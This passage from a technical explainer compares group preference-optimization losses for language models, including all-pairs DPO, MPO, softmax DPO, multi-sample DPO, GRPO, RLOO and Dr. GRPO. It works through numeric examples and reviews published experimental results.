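Only misordered pairs contribute, and they all contribute equally regardless of the gap between their scores. A pair in the right order contributes nothing, even if the lead is narrow. Apart from a division by length, a response's coefficient is therefore the number of worse responses that the policy scores above it, minus the number of better responses that the policy scores below it. If the policy's scores put the example responses in the same order as u does, B would get +1, C would get −1, and A and D would get nothing. A second term, ordinary fine-tuning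 on the best response, would also push A up.

In the main experiments, each prompt had four sampled responses and two from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The method started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with an average reward of −1.18, and reached −1.03 or −0.96, depending on how Yuan and colleagues sampled the responses. PPO also reached −1.03. In human comparisons with the PPO model, the method's −1.03 version won 27 times, lost 25 times, and tied 48 times. PPO kept four models in memory, while this method needed one or two.

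DPO's logistic loss has since largely replaced this penalty. Unlike the penalty, it keeps widening the gap between two responses after they are in the right order. Leng and colleagues still use two parts of the older method in their all-pairs training. They divide log-probabilities by response length and add a fine-tuning term, this time on all the winners.

All-pairs inherits a weakness from DPO in that winners and losers can lose probability together. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability then goes to responses outside the training data. The fine-tuning term addresses this weakness. Leng and colleagues found that without the term, the winners' implicit scores fell substantially under all-pairs and three other group losses, and that including it largely prevented the fall. The term raises each winner's coefficient by a constant, so the coefficients in a group no longer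 sum to zero, and a winner is still pushed up after it is well ahead of every loser.

### Training on large groups

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. A group of G responses split evenly into winners and losers has G²/4 pairs, which is 16 for a group of eight and 64 for a group of sixteen.

Statisticians have long looked for ways to avoid using every pair. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that an average over all the pairs in a sample, known as a U-statistic, has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. However, the computation it requires grows with the square of the sample size. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) shows that a number of sampled pairs proportional to the sample size is enough to learn at the same rate as with every pair. This would save little computation for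 language models, because comparing two implicit scores takes only a few arithmetic operations, while nearly all the computation goes into running the model on the responses.

The main difficulty is memory. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, needs the intermediate values (activations) from the model's forward pass. In the all-pairs loss, each response's coefficient depends on its opponents' scores, so a straightforward program runs the whole group through the model and keeps all the activations until it has computed the loss. Processing one pair at a time avoids storing the whole group's activations at once, but the model then has to process each response again for every opponent.

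The two-pass method of Leng and colleagues avoids both problems. Its steps are:

1. Run the model on every response without keeping activations, and compute the implicit scores.
2. Use the scores to compute every coefficient, and store the coefficients as fixed numbers.
3. Run the model on one response again, this time keeping activations. Backpropagate its log-probability multiplied by its coefficient, add the result to the running gradient, and discard the activations.
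4. Repeat step 3 for the other responses, then update the parameters once.

The next update starts again from step 1, because the scores have changed. For a group of eight winners and eight losers, the three ways of computing the same loss compare as follows:

| Method | Responses in memory at once | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group together | 16 | 16 |
| One pair at a time | 2 | 128 |
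| Two-pass method | 1 | 16, plus 16 forward only |

The two-pass gradient is exact because of the chain rule. The parameters affect the loss only through the G implicit scores, so

∇loss = sum over responses of (∂loss/∂uᵢ) × ∇uᵢ

The first factor depends on the whole group, but it is a single number that the program can compute from the scores alone. The second factor requires backpropagation, but only for response i. The program can therefore compute the two factors at different times, as long as the parameters don't change in between.

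The quantity that the second pass differentiates has the right gradient but the wrong value. In the example it equals 0.01, while the all-pairs loss is 0.50, so developers who want to track the loss must compute it separately. Its curvature also differs from the original loss's, which matters only for optimisers that use second derivatives. Rounding also causes small differences in the gradient. Leng and colleagues compared the gradients from the two-pass and whole-group methods on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 16-bit arithmetic. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction, was mostly above 0.98 and never below 0.96.

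The idea is much older than DPO. Burges, Ragno and Le used it to speed up RankNet in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*. They scored all the documents for a query, summed the gradients on each document's score from all its pairs, then backpropagated once per document. Training became 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer one. Training time grew almost linearly with the number of documents per query, rather than quadratically.

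Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, used the same separation to save memory when training text-retrieval models, whose loss compares each example with all the others in a batch. Their version stores a vector of derivatives for each example instead of one number, and takes about 20% longer than ordinary training in small chunks. With it, they trained a model on one consumer graphics card instead of the eight professional cards it had previously needed. *AFMRL* (2026) uses the technique to train a model that represents shopping products.

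By the same chain-rule argument, the two-pass method works for any loss that depends on the parameters only through the group's implicit scores, not just the all-pairs loss. Examples are the mean-versus-mean and pooled losses, which compare the winners and losers as sets.

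## Comparing the winners as a set with the losers as a set

The all-pairs loss compares responses two at a time and then averages the results. A set loss first combines the winners' implicit scores into one number and the losers' into another, then compares the two numbers.

### Averages and pooled scores

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. The mean-versus-mean loss is

−log σ(average u of the winners − average u of the losers)

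Leng and colleagues call this comparison Margin. With m winners and n losers, each winner has the coefficient (β / m) × (1 − σ(gap)) and each loser has −(β / n) × (1 − σ(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the winners' average and the losers' average. *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024), which is about models that recommend items to users, has an early version with one winner, so only the losers are averaged.

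The alternative is to define a set's pooled score as the logarithm of the sum of exp u over its members, where u is a response's score. The pooled score is never below the highest score in the set and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the set's size, so a response that scores well above the others largely determines it.

MPO, short for Multi-Preference Optimization, pools both sides. Its loss is

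−log(sum of exp u over the winners / sum of exp u over the whole group)

This equals −log σ(pooled score of the winners − pooled score of the losers), so MPO is also a single DPO loss between two sets. Let ρ be the fraction inside the logarithm, which is the winners' share of the total exp u. Gradient descent pushes up the winners' log-probabilities with a total weight of β(1 − ρ), divided among them in proportion to exp u. It pushes down the losers' log-probabilities with the same total weight, divided in the same way.

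The softmax loss pools only the losers, and compares each winner with them separately:

average over the winners w of −log σ(u(w) − pooled score of the losers)

The coefficient of a winner w is (β / m) × (1 − σ(u(w) − pooled score of the losers)). The losers' coefficients sum to the negative of the winners' total, and each loser's share is again proportional to its exp u.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derived this loss in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* for data with one winner, the item a user chose next, and many losers, the items the user did not choose. They start from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Summing its probabilities over every ranking that puts the chosen item first gives exp r(chosen) / (sum of exp r over all the items), and replacing r with u gives the loss. Leng and colleagues extend it to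 several winners by averaging.

Under the same model, the winners' share in MPO is the probability that the top-ranked response in the group is one of the winners, no matter which. In the softmax loss, each winner in turn has to rank above all the losers instead.

### What each loss does to the four responses

A and B are again the winners and C and D the losers, with β = 1 and implicit scores of 1, −1, 0 and −2. The winners average 0 and the losers −1, a gap of 1. The pooled scores are 1.13 for the winners and 0.13 for the losers, which also differ by exactly 1 because C is one point below A and D is one point below B. Mean-versus-mean and MPO therefore have the same loss and the same total push here, but they divide the push differently among the responses.

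| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| MPO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.46 | −0.06 |

Mean-versus-mean comparison treats all members of a set the same. B gets no extra upward push for trailing C, and D gets as strong a downward push as C even though the policy has already moved well away from D. The policy learns that the winning responses are better as a group, but not which responses it ranks incorrectly.

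MPO pushes A about seven times as hard as B. The ratio is exp(u(A) − u(B)), so it grows as the gap between u(A) and u(B) widens. If A and B were two correct solutions to a maths problem, MPO would mostly reinforce the one that training had already made more likely, and the policy might stop producing the other. The total push shrinks as the winners' share approaches one, which limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

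The size of this effect depends heavily on β. *SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the MPO paper, describes the loss with additional weights based on the rewards, and the later version reports runs with β = 0.01. At that value, the log-ratios of two winners, log(π/π₀), must differ by 200 for one to get about seven times the other's push. Winners whose log-ratios differ by 20 get nearly equal pushes.

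The softmax loss gives more weight to B, the winner that is behind, and puts 88% of the downward push on C, the stronger loser. Chen and colleagues call losers like C hard negatives and see the extra weight on them as the main advantage of the loss, because these are the items a recommender is most likely to choose by mistake. This is only roughly true, because a high u doesn't mean a high probability. Chen and colleagues equate u with absolute preference only when the reference policy is close to uniform. Concentrating on the strongest loser also makes a wrong label more harmful. If C were actually the better response, the softmax loss would push it down almost twice as hard as all-pairs would.

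A comparison with one winner isolates the effect of pooling. Suppose A wins and B, C and D lose. Averaging the losers gives each a coefficient of −0.04, while pooling them gives −0.09 to B, −0.24 to C and −0.03 to D. The total of the losers' coefficients is also three times as large with pooling, because a pool of three losers is harder to beat than their average.

### A small loss with a pair still in the wrong order

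The mean-versus-mean loss can never exceed the all-pairs loss on the same group. Write ℓ(z) for −log σ(z). The average of u(w) − u(l) over all mn pairs is the winners' average minus the losers' average, so the two losses are

mean-versus-mean = ℓ(average gap)

all-pairs = average of ℓ(gap)

The curve ℓ is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere: its second derivative is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always positive. For a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

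mean-versus-mean ≤ all-pairs

The two are equal only if every pair has the same gap.

A large lead in one pair can therefore hide a misordered pair. Suppose A's implicit score rises from 1 to 9 and nothing else changes. The policy still ranks C above B, but the losses now differ widely:

| Loss | Value | Push on B |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| MPO | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
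| Softmax | 0.70 | 0.38 |

MPO has the same problem more severely, because A alone makes up nearly the whole sum. The all-pairs and softmax losses keep pushing B up. If the all-pairs loss is below log 2 / (mn), which is 0.17 here, every pair must be in the right order, because a single misordered pair contributes more than that. No positive value of the mean-versus-mean or MPO loss guarantees this, because one winner far enough ahead can bring either loss arbitrarily close to zero.

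The corresponding threshold for the softmax loss is (log 2) / m. It enforces a stricter condition because every winner must score above the losers' pooled score, not just above each loser. The softmax loss is never below the all-pairs loss, because the pooled score is at least as high as any single loser's.

The blind spot matters more when the labels are reliable. If an automatic check has shown that B is right and C is wrong, a loss that stops correcting the pair wastes useful information. Stopping does little harm if the labels rest on a one-point difference in reward.

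### The same first step

When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy and every implicit score is zero. The four losses then push in exactly the same direction. Each one moves the parameters along

β × constant × (average ∇log π of the winners − average ∇log π of the losers)

This is because responses with equal scores have equal coefficients within each set. For all-pairs and mean-versus-mean, σ(0) = 1/2, so the constant is 1/2. In MPO, the winners' share is m / (m + n), so the constant is n / (m + n). In the softmax loss, each winner competes with n equal losers and has a modelled probability of 1 / (n + 1), so the constant is n / (n + 1).

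The constants matter when the number of winners varies between prompts, as it does with automatic checks. For groups of eight they are:

| Loss | One winner | Four winners | Seven winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean-versus-mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MPO | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Softmax | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Because MPO pools responses, it initially gives harder problems more weight, so a problem the policy solved once in eight attempts gets seven times as much weight as one it solved seven times. If every prompt has the same split, such as eight winners and eight losers, every prompt gets the same initial weight. That weight then acts like a change in the learning rate, and an optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels its effect.

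The directions differ only as the scores spread out. When one winner scores higher than the others, all-pairs and softmax push it up less than the other winners, mean-versus-mean pushes all winners up equally, and MPO pushes it up more. When one loser scores higher than the others, every loss except mean-versus-mean pushes it down more than the other losers.

How soon this happens depends on how far apart the implicit scores get. A small β keeps them close together. Dividing log-probabilities by response length, as Leng and colleagues do, also shrinks the differences, although they use a much larger β to compensate. If most scores in a group stay within a few tenths of each other, the four losses behave almost identically throughout training. This may partly explain why Leng and colleagues found little difference between the results of the four losses. In one set of training curves with β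 = 2, all four also produced a wider gap between winners and losers than random-pair DPO did.

### Reward weights in MPO

W-MPO, the weighted version of MPO, is meant to restore some of the reward information that the labels drop. It multiplies each exp u by a weight that depends on how far the response's reward is from the group mean, to give unusually good and bad responses more influence.

Gupta and colleagues give two formulas for the weight, and these have opposite effects on the losers. In one, the weight is exp(α × distance from the mean), where α is a positive constant and the distance is always positive, so the worst loser gets the largest weight. In the other, the deviation keeps its sign, so the worst loser gets the smallest. With α = 1 and a mean split, A is the only winner of the four responses, and the formulas give:

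| Weight | Push on A | B's share of the downward push | C's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Absolute deviation | 0.03 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Signed deviation | 0.002 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Both weights change the balance among the losers, but they also cut the push on A by more than 90%. Multiplying exp u by a weight is equivalent to adding a bonus to u, so the loss treats A's high reward as if the policy had already learned to prefer A. The wider gap that Llama 2 required for stronger preferences had the opposite effect. When a group has several winners, W-MPO shifts the push towards the one with the highest reward. With only two responses, both are equally far from the mean, so the absolute weights cancel and the loss reduces to plain DPO.

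The weights may have had hardly any effect in the published experiments. The code printed with the paper uses absolute deviations, divides the rewards by α, and multiplies the result by β. Gupta and colleagues recommend α = 10 and a β between 0.01 and 0.05. With those settings and UltraFeedback's ratings of 0 to 10, no weight can exceed 1.05, so it is hard to attribute W-MPO's better scores to the weights. In a separate test on the Mistral base model, compressing the rewards by another factor of ten lowered the win rate from 20.3% to 14.4%, even though smaller rewards bring the weights closer to one and the loss closer to plain MPO, which scored 18.4%.

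### MPO's results on AlpacaEval 2

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the first two rows, Gupta and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's stored responses. For the last two, each model generated five responses per prompt, and the two that a reward model scored highest were used as winners and the two it scored lowest as losers.

| Starting model | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
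| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 18.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 49.0% | 52.1% |

MPO is ahead in every row, but three of its four leads over DPO are under two points, and the standard errors reported for the Instruct models are about 1.4 points. The lead on Llama 3 8B Instruct is large, but the runs may differ in more than the loss, because Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figures for both Instruct models from another paper. Xiao and colleagues reached 45.2% from the same Llama model with ordinary DPO, using the best and worst of five responses.

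A further run tested whether pooling the losers is enough. It used the highest-rated response as the only winner and pooled the other three, which makes MPO identical to the softmax loss. It scored 15.2% on Mistral and 17.3% on Llama 3, roughly level with DPO, so the improvement on this data seems to require more than one possible winner.

The two-by-two version processes more responses per prompt than DPO and takes longer per step, so Gupta and colleagues also compared the methods on Mistral at equal training times. MPO stayed ahead at every checkpoint. MPO trained on a quarter of the data also had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO trained on half.

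### Does a larger set reduce bias?

Gupta and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such gains. Take some measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. The bias is the difference between the trained policy's average length and the average length of all acceptable responses. Their theorem states that with k winners per prompt,

expected bias ≤ σ_max / √k

where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among the acceptable responses to any prompt. If lengths vary by 100 words, the bound is 100 words with one winner and 50 with four.

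The theorem assumes that the winners are independent draws from the acceptable responses, that the attribute's variance has a single upper bound that holds for all prompts, and that the model can represent the true distribution. The proof starts from the standard fact that the average of k independent draws is typically within σ/√k of the true average. It then sets the trained policy's average equal to the average of the sampled winners.

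That last step doesn't establish anything about MPO, because the proof never uses the loss. Fine-tuning on the winners would ideally reproduce their average, but MPO depends only on the winners' combined share and tends to favour whichever winner is ahead. The theorem also leaves out the losers, which affect where the policy ends up.

Even if a method did copy the winners' average, the bound would do little to explain why larger sets should help. Gupta and colleagues define the bias as an average over all prompts, so independent errors on different prompts mostly cancel. With N prompts and k winners per prompt, the typical error is at most about σ_max / √(kN). For UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and a spread of 100 words, that is 0.4 words with one winner per prompt. The way winners are selected can cause a much larger bias. If a reward model gives long responses higher scores, the winners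 are not independent draws from the acceptable responses, and taking more of them doesn't remove the bias.

### Pooling answers to a reversed question

*DGPO* (2026) applies a pooled loss to an unusual choice of losers, which are meant to be correct answers to a different question. A teacher model first writes a reversed version of each of 817 maths problems. For example, if the original problem asks for the mean of all three-digit palindromes, which is 550, a reversed version gives the mean and asks for their sum. Another model then writes three solutions to each question. Solutions to the question in the prompt are the winners, and solutions to its reversed version are the losers.

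The loss pools the winners and the losers separately and compares the two pools, as MPO does. It replaces u with the average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy. A small extra network estimates how well each solution fits the question, and this estimate raises or lowers the solution's weight in its pool. At this scale, pooling behaves much like averaging. Ignoring the extra network, if two winners differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one gets only about 13% more push than the other.

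On the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 24.7%. The score on AIME-25, a competition benchmark, rose from 0% to 10%, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained. Over three repeated runs, the AIME-25 score averaged 6.7% with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, so much of the improvement could be chance. Without the extra network, average accuracy was 21.8%, slightly below the untrained model's, so the experiment provides no evidence that the pooled comparison helps by itself.

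The already post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B improved more reliably, from 27.5% to 30.9%. Its AIME-25 score rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, and repeated runs averaged 25.6% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. *DGPO* doesn't report a run of this model without the extra network.

### When the preference is about the set itself

So far, each response has been labeled a winner or loser individually, and the set loss has combined those labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, consider properties that no single response has. For example, if a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better an answer than 7, but a model that answers 7 nearly every time is a poor random number generator. Detecting this requires a set of its answers.

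Wang and colleagues derive the loss for their method, multi-sample DPO, by applying the DPO argument to whole sets. Each set has a reward, and the probability that one set beats another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. A set's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Because the responses are sampled independently, the probability of a set is the product of its members' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Dividing by the set's size turns the sum into an average, which gives the mean-versus-mean loss. Wang and colleagues also test a variant that replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the gap in the two sets' averages and a fixed target.

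In the random-number experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 3,000 pairs of sets. The winning sets were uniformly distributed over a short range of integers, and the losing sets were not. On 100 test prompts, the multi-sample model produced a more even distribution than ordinary DPO 80% of the time. With the squared loss, the figure was 95%. Both methods also needed a fine-tuning term on the winners. Without it, the model tended to produce numbers outside the requested range.

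A second experiment targeted gender and race bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each occupation, the winning set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three racial categories. The losing set came from the original model. The table shows a diversity index, which is one minus the sum of the categories' squared shares. Its maximum is 0.5 for two categories and 0.67 for three.

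| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Multi-sample DPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Fine-tuning on the balanced images, without any comparisons, achieved most of the improvement. Multi-sample DPO added a smaller amount, and ordinary DPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning.

For fiction, the winning stories came from Llama 3 8B with instructions to write in five different genres, and the losing ones came from the older Llama 2 7B without those instructions. Training with five stories per set instead of three raised the quality score from 10.7 to 11.5 out of 14, but made the mix of genres slightly less even, with the KL divergence from an even mix rising from 0.126 to 0.142. DPO had the lowest quality score, 10.6, and the least even mix, with a divergence of 0.170.

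The loss can't represent a preference for variety as such, because a set's score is the average of its members' scores. Suppose the set {3, 7} should beat both {3, 3} and {7, 7}. The first comparison requires u(7) > u(3), and the second requires u(3) > u(7). If both kinds of losing set are equally common, their gradients cancel at the start and the policy doesn't change, even if it strongly favours 7. The method works when the losing sets favour the same number as the model, because 7 is then more common among the losers than among the winners. The loss keeps pushing against 7 after the distribution becomes even, but the push weakens as the gap between the sets' scores grows, and the fine-tuning term on the balanced winners helps to hold the policy in place.

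Set comparisons are also useful when the preference is about the quality of individual responses but the labels are unreliable. A stronger model writes better responses on average, but any one of them may be worse than a weaker model's. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread for both models, and the stronger model wins 70% of single comparisons, the average quality of five of its responses is higher than that of five from the weaker model about 88% of the time. Labelling sets by which model wrote them is therefore more accurate than labelling single pairs that way.

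Wang and colleagues tested this with responses from the 70-billion and 8-billion versions of Llama 3. When they assumed that the larger model always won, training with two or three responses per set beat training with single pairs. When GPT-4o judged the comparisons instead, larger sets had no clear advantage. The larger sets contained more responses in the second test too, so extra data alone doesn't seem to explain the gain in the first, where the labels were noisy. A plausible explanation is that single-pair DPO can weight mislabelled pairs most heavily, while mean-versus-mean gives a mislabelled response no more weight than the other members of its set.

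## Scoring each response against the group average

The set losses need labels because they compare winners with losers, but Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses rewards directly. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and the difference determines how much a training step raises or lowers that response's probability.

### One round of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the method for maths problems. One round has five steps:

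1. The current policy writes G responses to each prompt in a batch. Call this version of the policy π_old, because the last step will change it.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the standardised advantages.
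5. It assigns each response's advantage to all of that response's tokens, then takes one or more gradient steps on a clipped objective.

In the running example, the rewards are 9, 4, 3 and 2, and their mean is 4.5. The differences from the mean are 4.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The average of their squares is 7.25, so the standard deviation is 2.69, and the advantages are 1.67 for A, −0.19 for B, −0.56 for C and −0.93 for D.

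As with a mean split, A's high reward leaves B below the average, so GRPO makes B less likely even though it is the second-best response. A very high reward can also shrink the differences between the other responses' advantages. If A scored 90 instead of 9, its advantage would rise only to 1.73, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3. B's advantage would fall to −0.55, close to C's −0.58 and D's −0.60.

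Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 4.09, 4.04, 4.03 and 4.02 give the same advantages as 9, 4, 3 and 2, although the gaps between them are a hundred times smaller.

The clipped objective comes from PPO. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under π_old. The token contributes

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage)

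where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small constant such as 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. If it is negative, the gradient vanishes once ρ drops below 1 − ε. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient.

At the first gradient step after sampling, every ρ equals 1, so clipping has no effect. The main *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step per round, so clipping never affected it. Clipping matters more when developers take many steps on the same samples. *DAPO* made the upper limit looser than the lower one, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses this version with the same standardised advantages.

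GRPO originally included a KL penalty as a separate term in the objective, so the implicit score u doesn't enter the advantage. The main *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question and a penalty constant of 0.04. It raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores every reasoning step, standardises all the step rewards in a group together, and gives each token the sum of the standardised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. In a comparison on a smaller model, this version did better than the one with a single reward per response.

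### RLOO and Dr. GRPO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses in the group. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this existing method to training language models on human preferences. Lambert notes that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response.

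Breaking it does no harm here. If b is the mean of the other rewards, the group mean is (r + (G − 1)b) / G, and therefore

r − group mean = ((G − 1) / G) × (r − b)

Including a response's own reward in the group average shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 3/4 in a group of four and 63/64 in a group of 64. A slightly higher learning rate offsets this.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The three methods give these advantages in the running example:

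| Response | Reward | GRPO | RLOO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.67 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| C | 3 | −0.56 | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| D | 2 | −0.93 | −3.33 | −2.50 |

The columns are proportional, so within one group the methods differ only in step size. Across groups, they also weight prompts differently, because GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt.

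Lambert adds that, in practice, GRPO and RLOO differ mainly in clipping and in where the KL penalty goes. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so they compare r − u. In the running example, B's r − u equals the group's average, so RLOO no longer pushes B down.

Ahmadian and colleagues dropped PPO's clipping as well. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients are much less erratic than those of a system learning from scratch. In their experiments on dialogue and summarisation, RLOO did better than PPO, DPO and fine-tuning on the best sample.

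*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO to remove two biases. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. The other comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −0.5. The penalty per token is 0.005 for the short answer and 0.0005 for the long one, so the policy can learn to write longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length.

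To test the change, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy. This supports their account of the length bias but provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because they removed both divisions at once.

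### Mean-centring as a comparison of pairs

GRPO seems to compare responses with an average, not with each other. But subtracting the mean is equivalent to comparing every pair in the group. Write gᵢ for ∇log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that makes response i more likely, and r̄ for the mean reward. Then

sum over i of (rᵢ − r̄) gᵢ = (1 / 2G) × sum over all i and j of (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

To prove this, multiply out the product on the right:

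(rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ) = rᵢgᵢ + rⱼgⱼ − rᵢgⱼ − rⱼgᵢ

Summed over all i and j, the first two terms each give G × (sum of rᵢgᵢ). The last two each give −(sum of the rewards) × (sum of the gradients), which is −G r̄ × (sum of gᵢ). The total is 2G × (sum of (rᵢ − r̄)gᵢ), and dividing by 2G gives the left-hand side.

The double sum counts each pair twice. Each pair therefore pushes its better response up by the reward gap divided by G, and its worse response down by the same amount. In the example:

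| Pair | Reward gap | Share of the total push |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 7 | 32% |
| A over C | 6 | 27% |
| A over B | 5 | 23% |
| B over D | 2 | 9% |
| B over C | 1 | 5% |
| C over D | 1 | 5% |

B beats C by one point and D by two, but loses to A by five. These differences sum to −2, and dividing by four gives the −0.5 in the Dr. GRPO column. Training therefore makes B less likely, even though it wins two of its three comparisons.

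Mean-centring is therefore an all-pairs scheme with a different weight. The all-pairs loss weights a pair by how badly the policy's implicit scores misorder it, while mean-centring weights it by the reward gap, regardless of the policy's current ranking. The misordered pair, B over C, provided 56% of the push in the all-pairs example but provides only 5% here. Mean-centring is therefore slow to correct small mistakes, but it is also less sensitive to small errors in the rewards. If a judge swapped the scores of B and C, their advantages would also swap, but both would still be negative. Under a top-two split, the same error would turn B from a winner into a loser.

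Linear weights also simplify the computation. The differences between a response's reward and each reward in the group sum to G times the difference between that reward and the group mean, so a program never has to form the pairs. The coefficients depend only on the rewards, so they are known before the gradient computation starts. GRPO can therefore process responses one at a time without the extra forward pass that the two-pass method needs for all-pairs.

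The pairwise form also helps to explain why the group mean is a good baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from a single pair of independent samples. The quantity

½ (r₁ − r₂)(g₁ − g₂)

is already an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. The RLOO gradient is the average of this quantity over all pairs in the group, which makes it a U-statistic. Standard results then split its error into two parts. The larger part shrinks in proportion to 1/G and equals the whole error of an ideal method whose baseline is the policy's exact expected reward on the prompt. The remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/G².

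For large groups, the average of the sampled rewards works as well as knowing the expected reward exactly. Zhou and colleagues consider the remaining difference negligible at the 64 samples used in *DeepSeekMath*. They also prove that, in the limit, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error. This second result assumes that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its gradient, which could be false if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Their main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but a supplement extends part of the analysis to the version that includes it.

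### Right-or-wrong rewards

Rewards from an automatic check are usually 1 or 0, which simplifies the formulas. If q is the share of correct responses in the group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Each correct response then has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and each wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). For example, if only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38.

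Averaging advantage times gradient over the group gives

√(q(1 − q)) × (average gradient of the winners − average gradient of the losers)

because the winners make up a share q of the group, and q × √((1 − q)/q) = √(q(1 − q)). The losers' total has the same size and the opposite sign. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because the factor in front is the number that GRPO divides by. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the factor is the square of that number, q(1 − q). The identity is exact for the first gradient step after sampling, if one ignores the KL penalty and the division by length.

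The all-pairs, mean-versus-mean, MPO and softmax losses take the same direction at the very start of training, when all implicit scores are zero. They depart from it as the scores spread out, whereas GRPO returns to it at the start of every round. The methods also weight prompts differently. For groups of eight, the factors are:

| Method | One correct | Four correct | Seven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
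| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| All-pairs at the start, with β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bay and Yearick conclude that the standard deviation is the size of the training update. That holds only if the difference between the two average gradients has the same length in every group. It does in the one-parameter policy they use for their calculations, but in a language model the length varies. For example, a single winner's gradient is usually longer than the average of four winners' gradients, because averaging cancels some of the differences between them.

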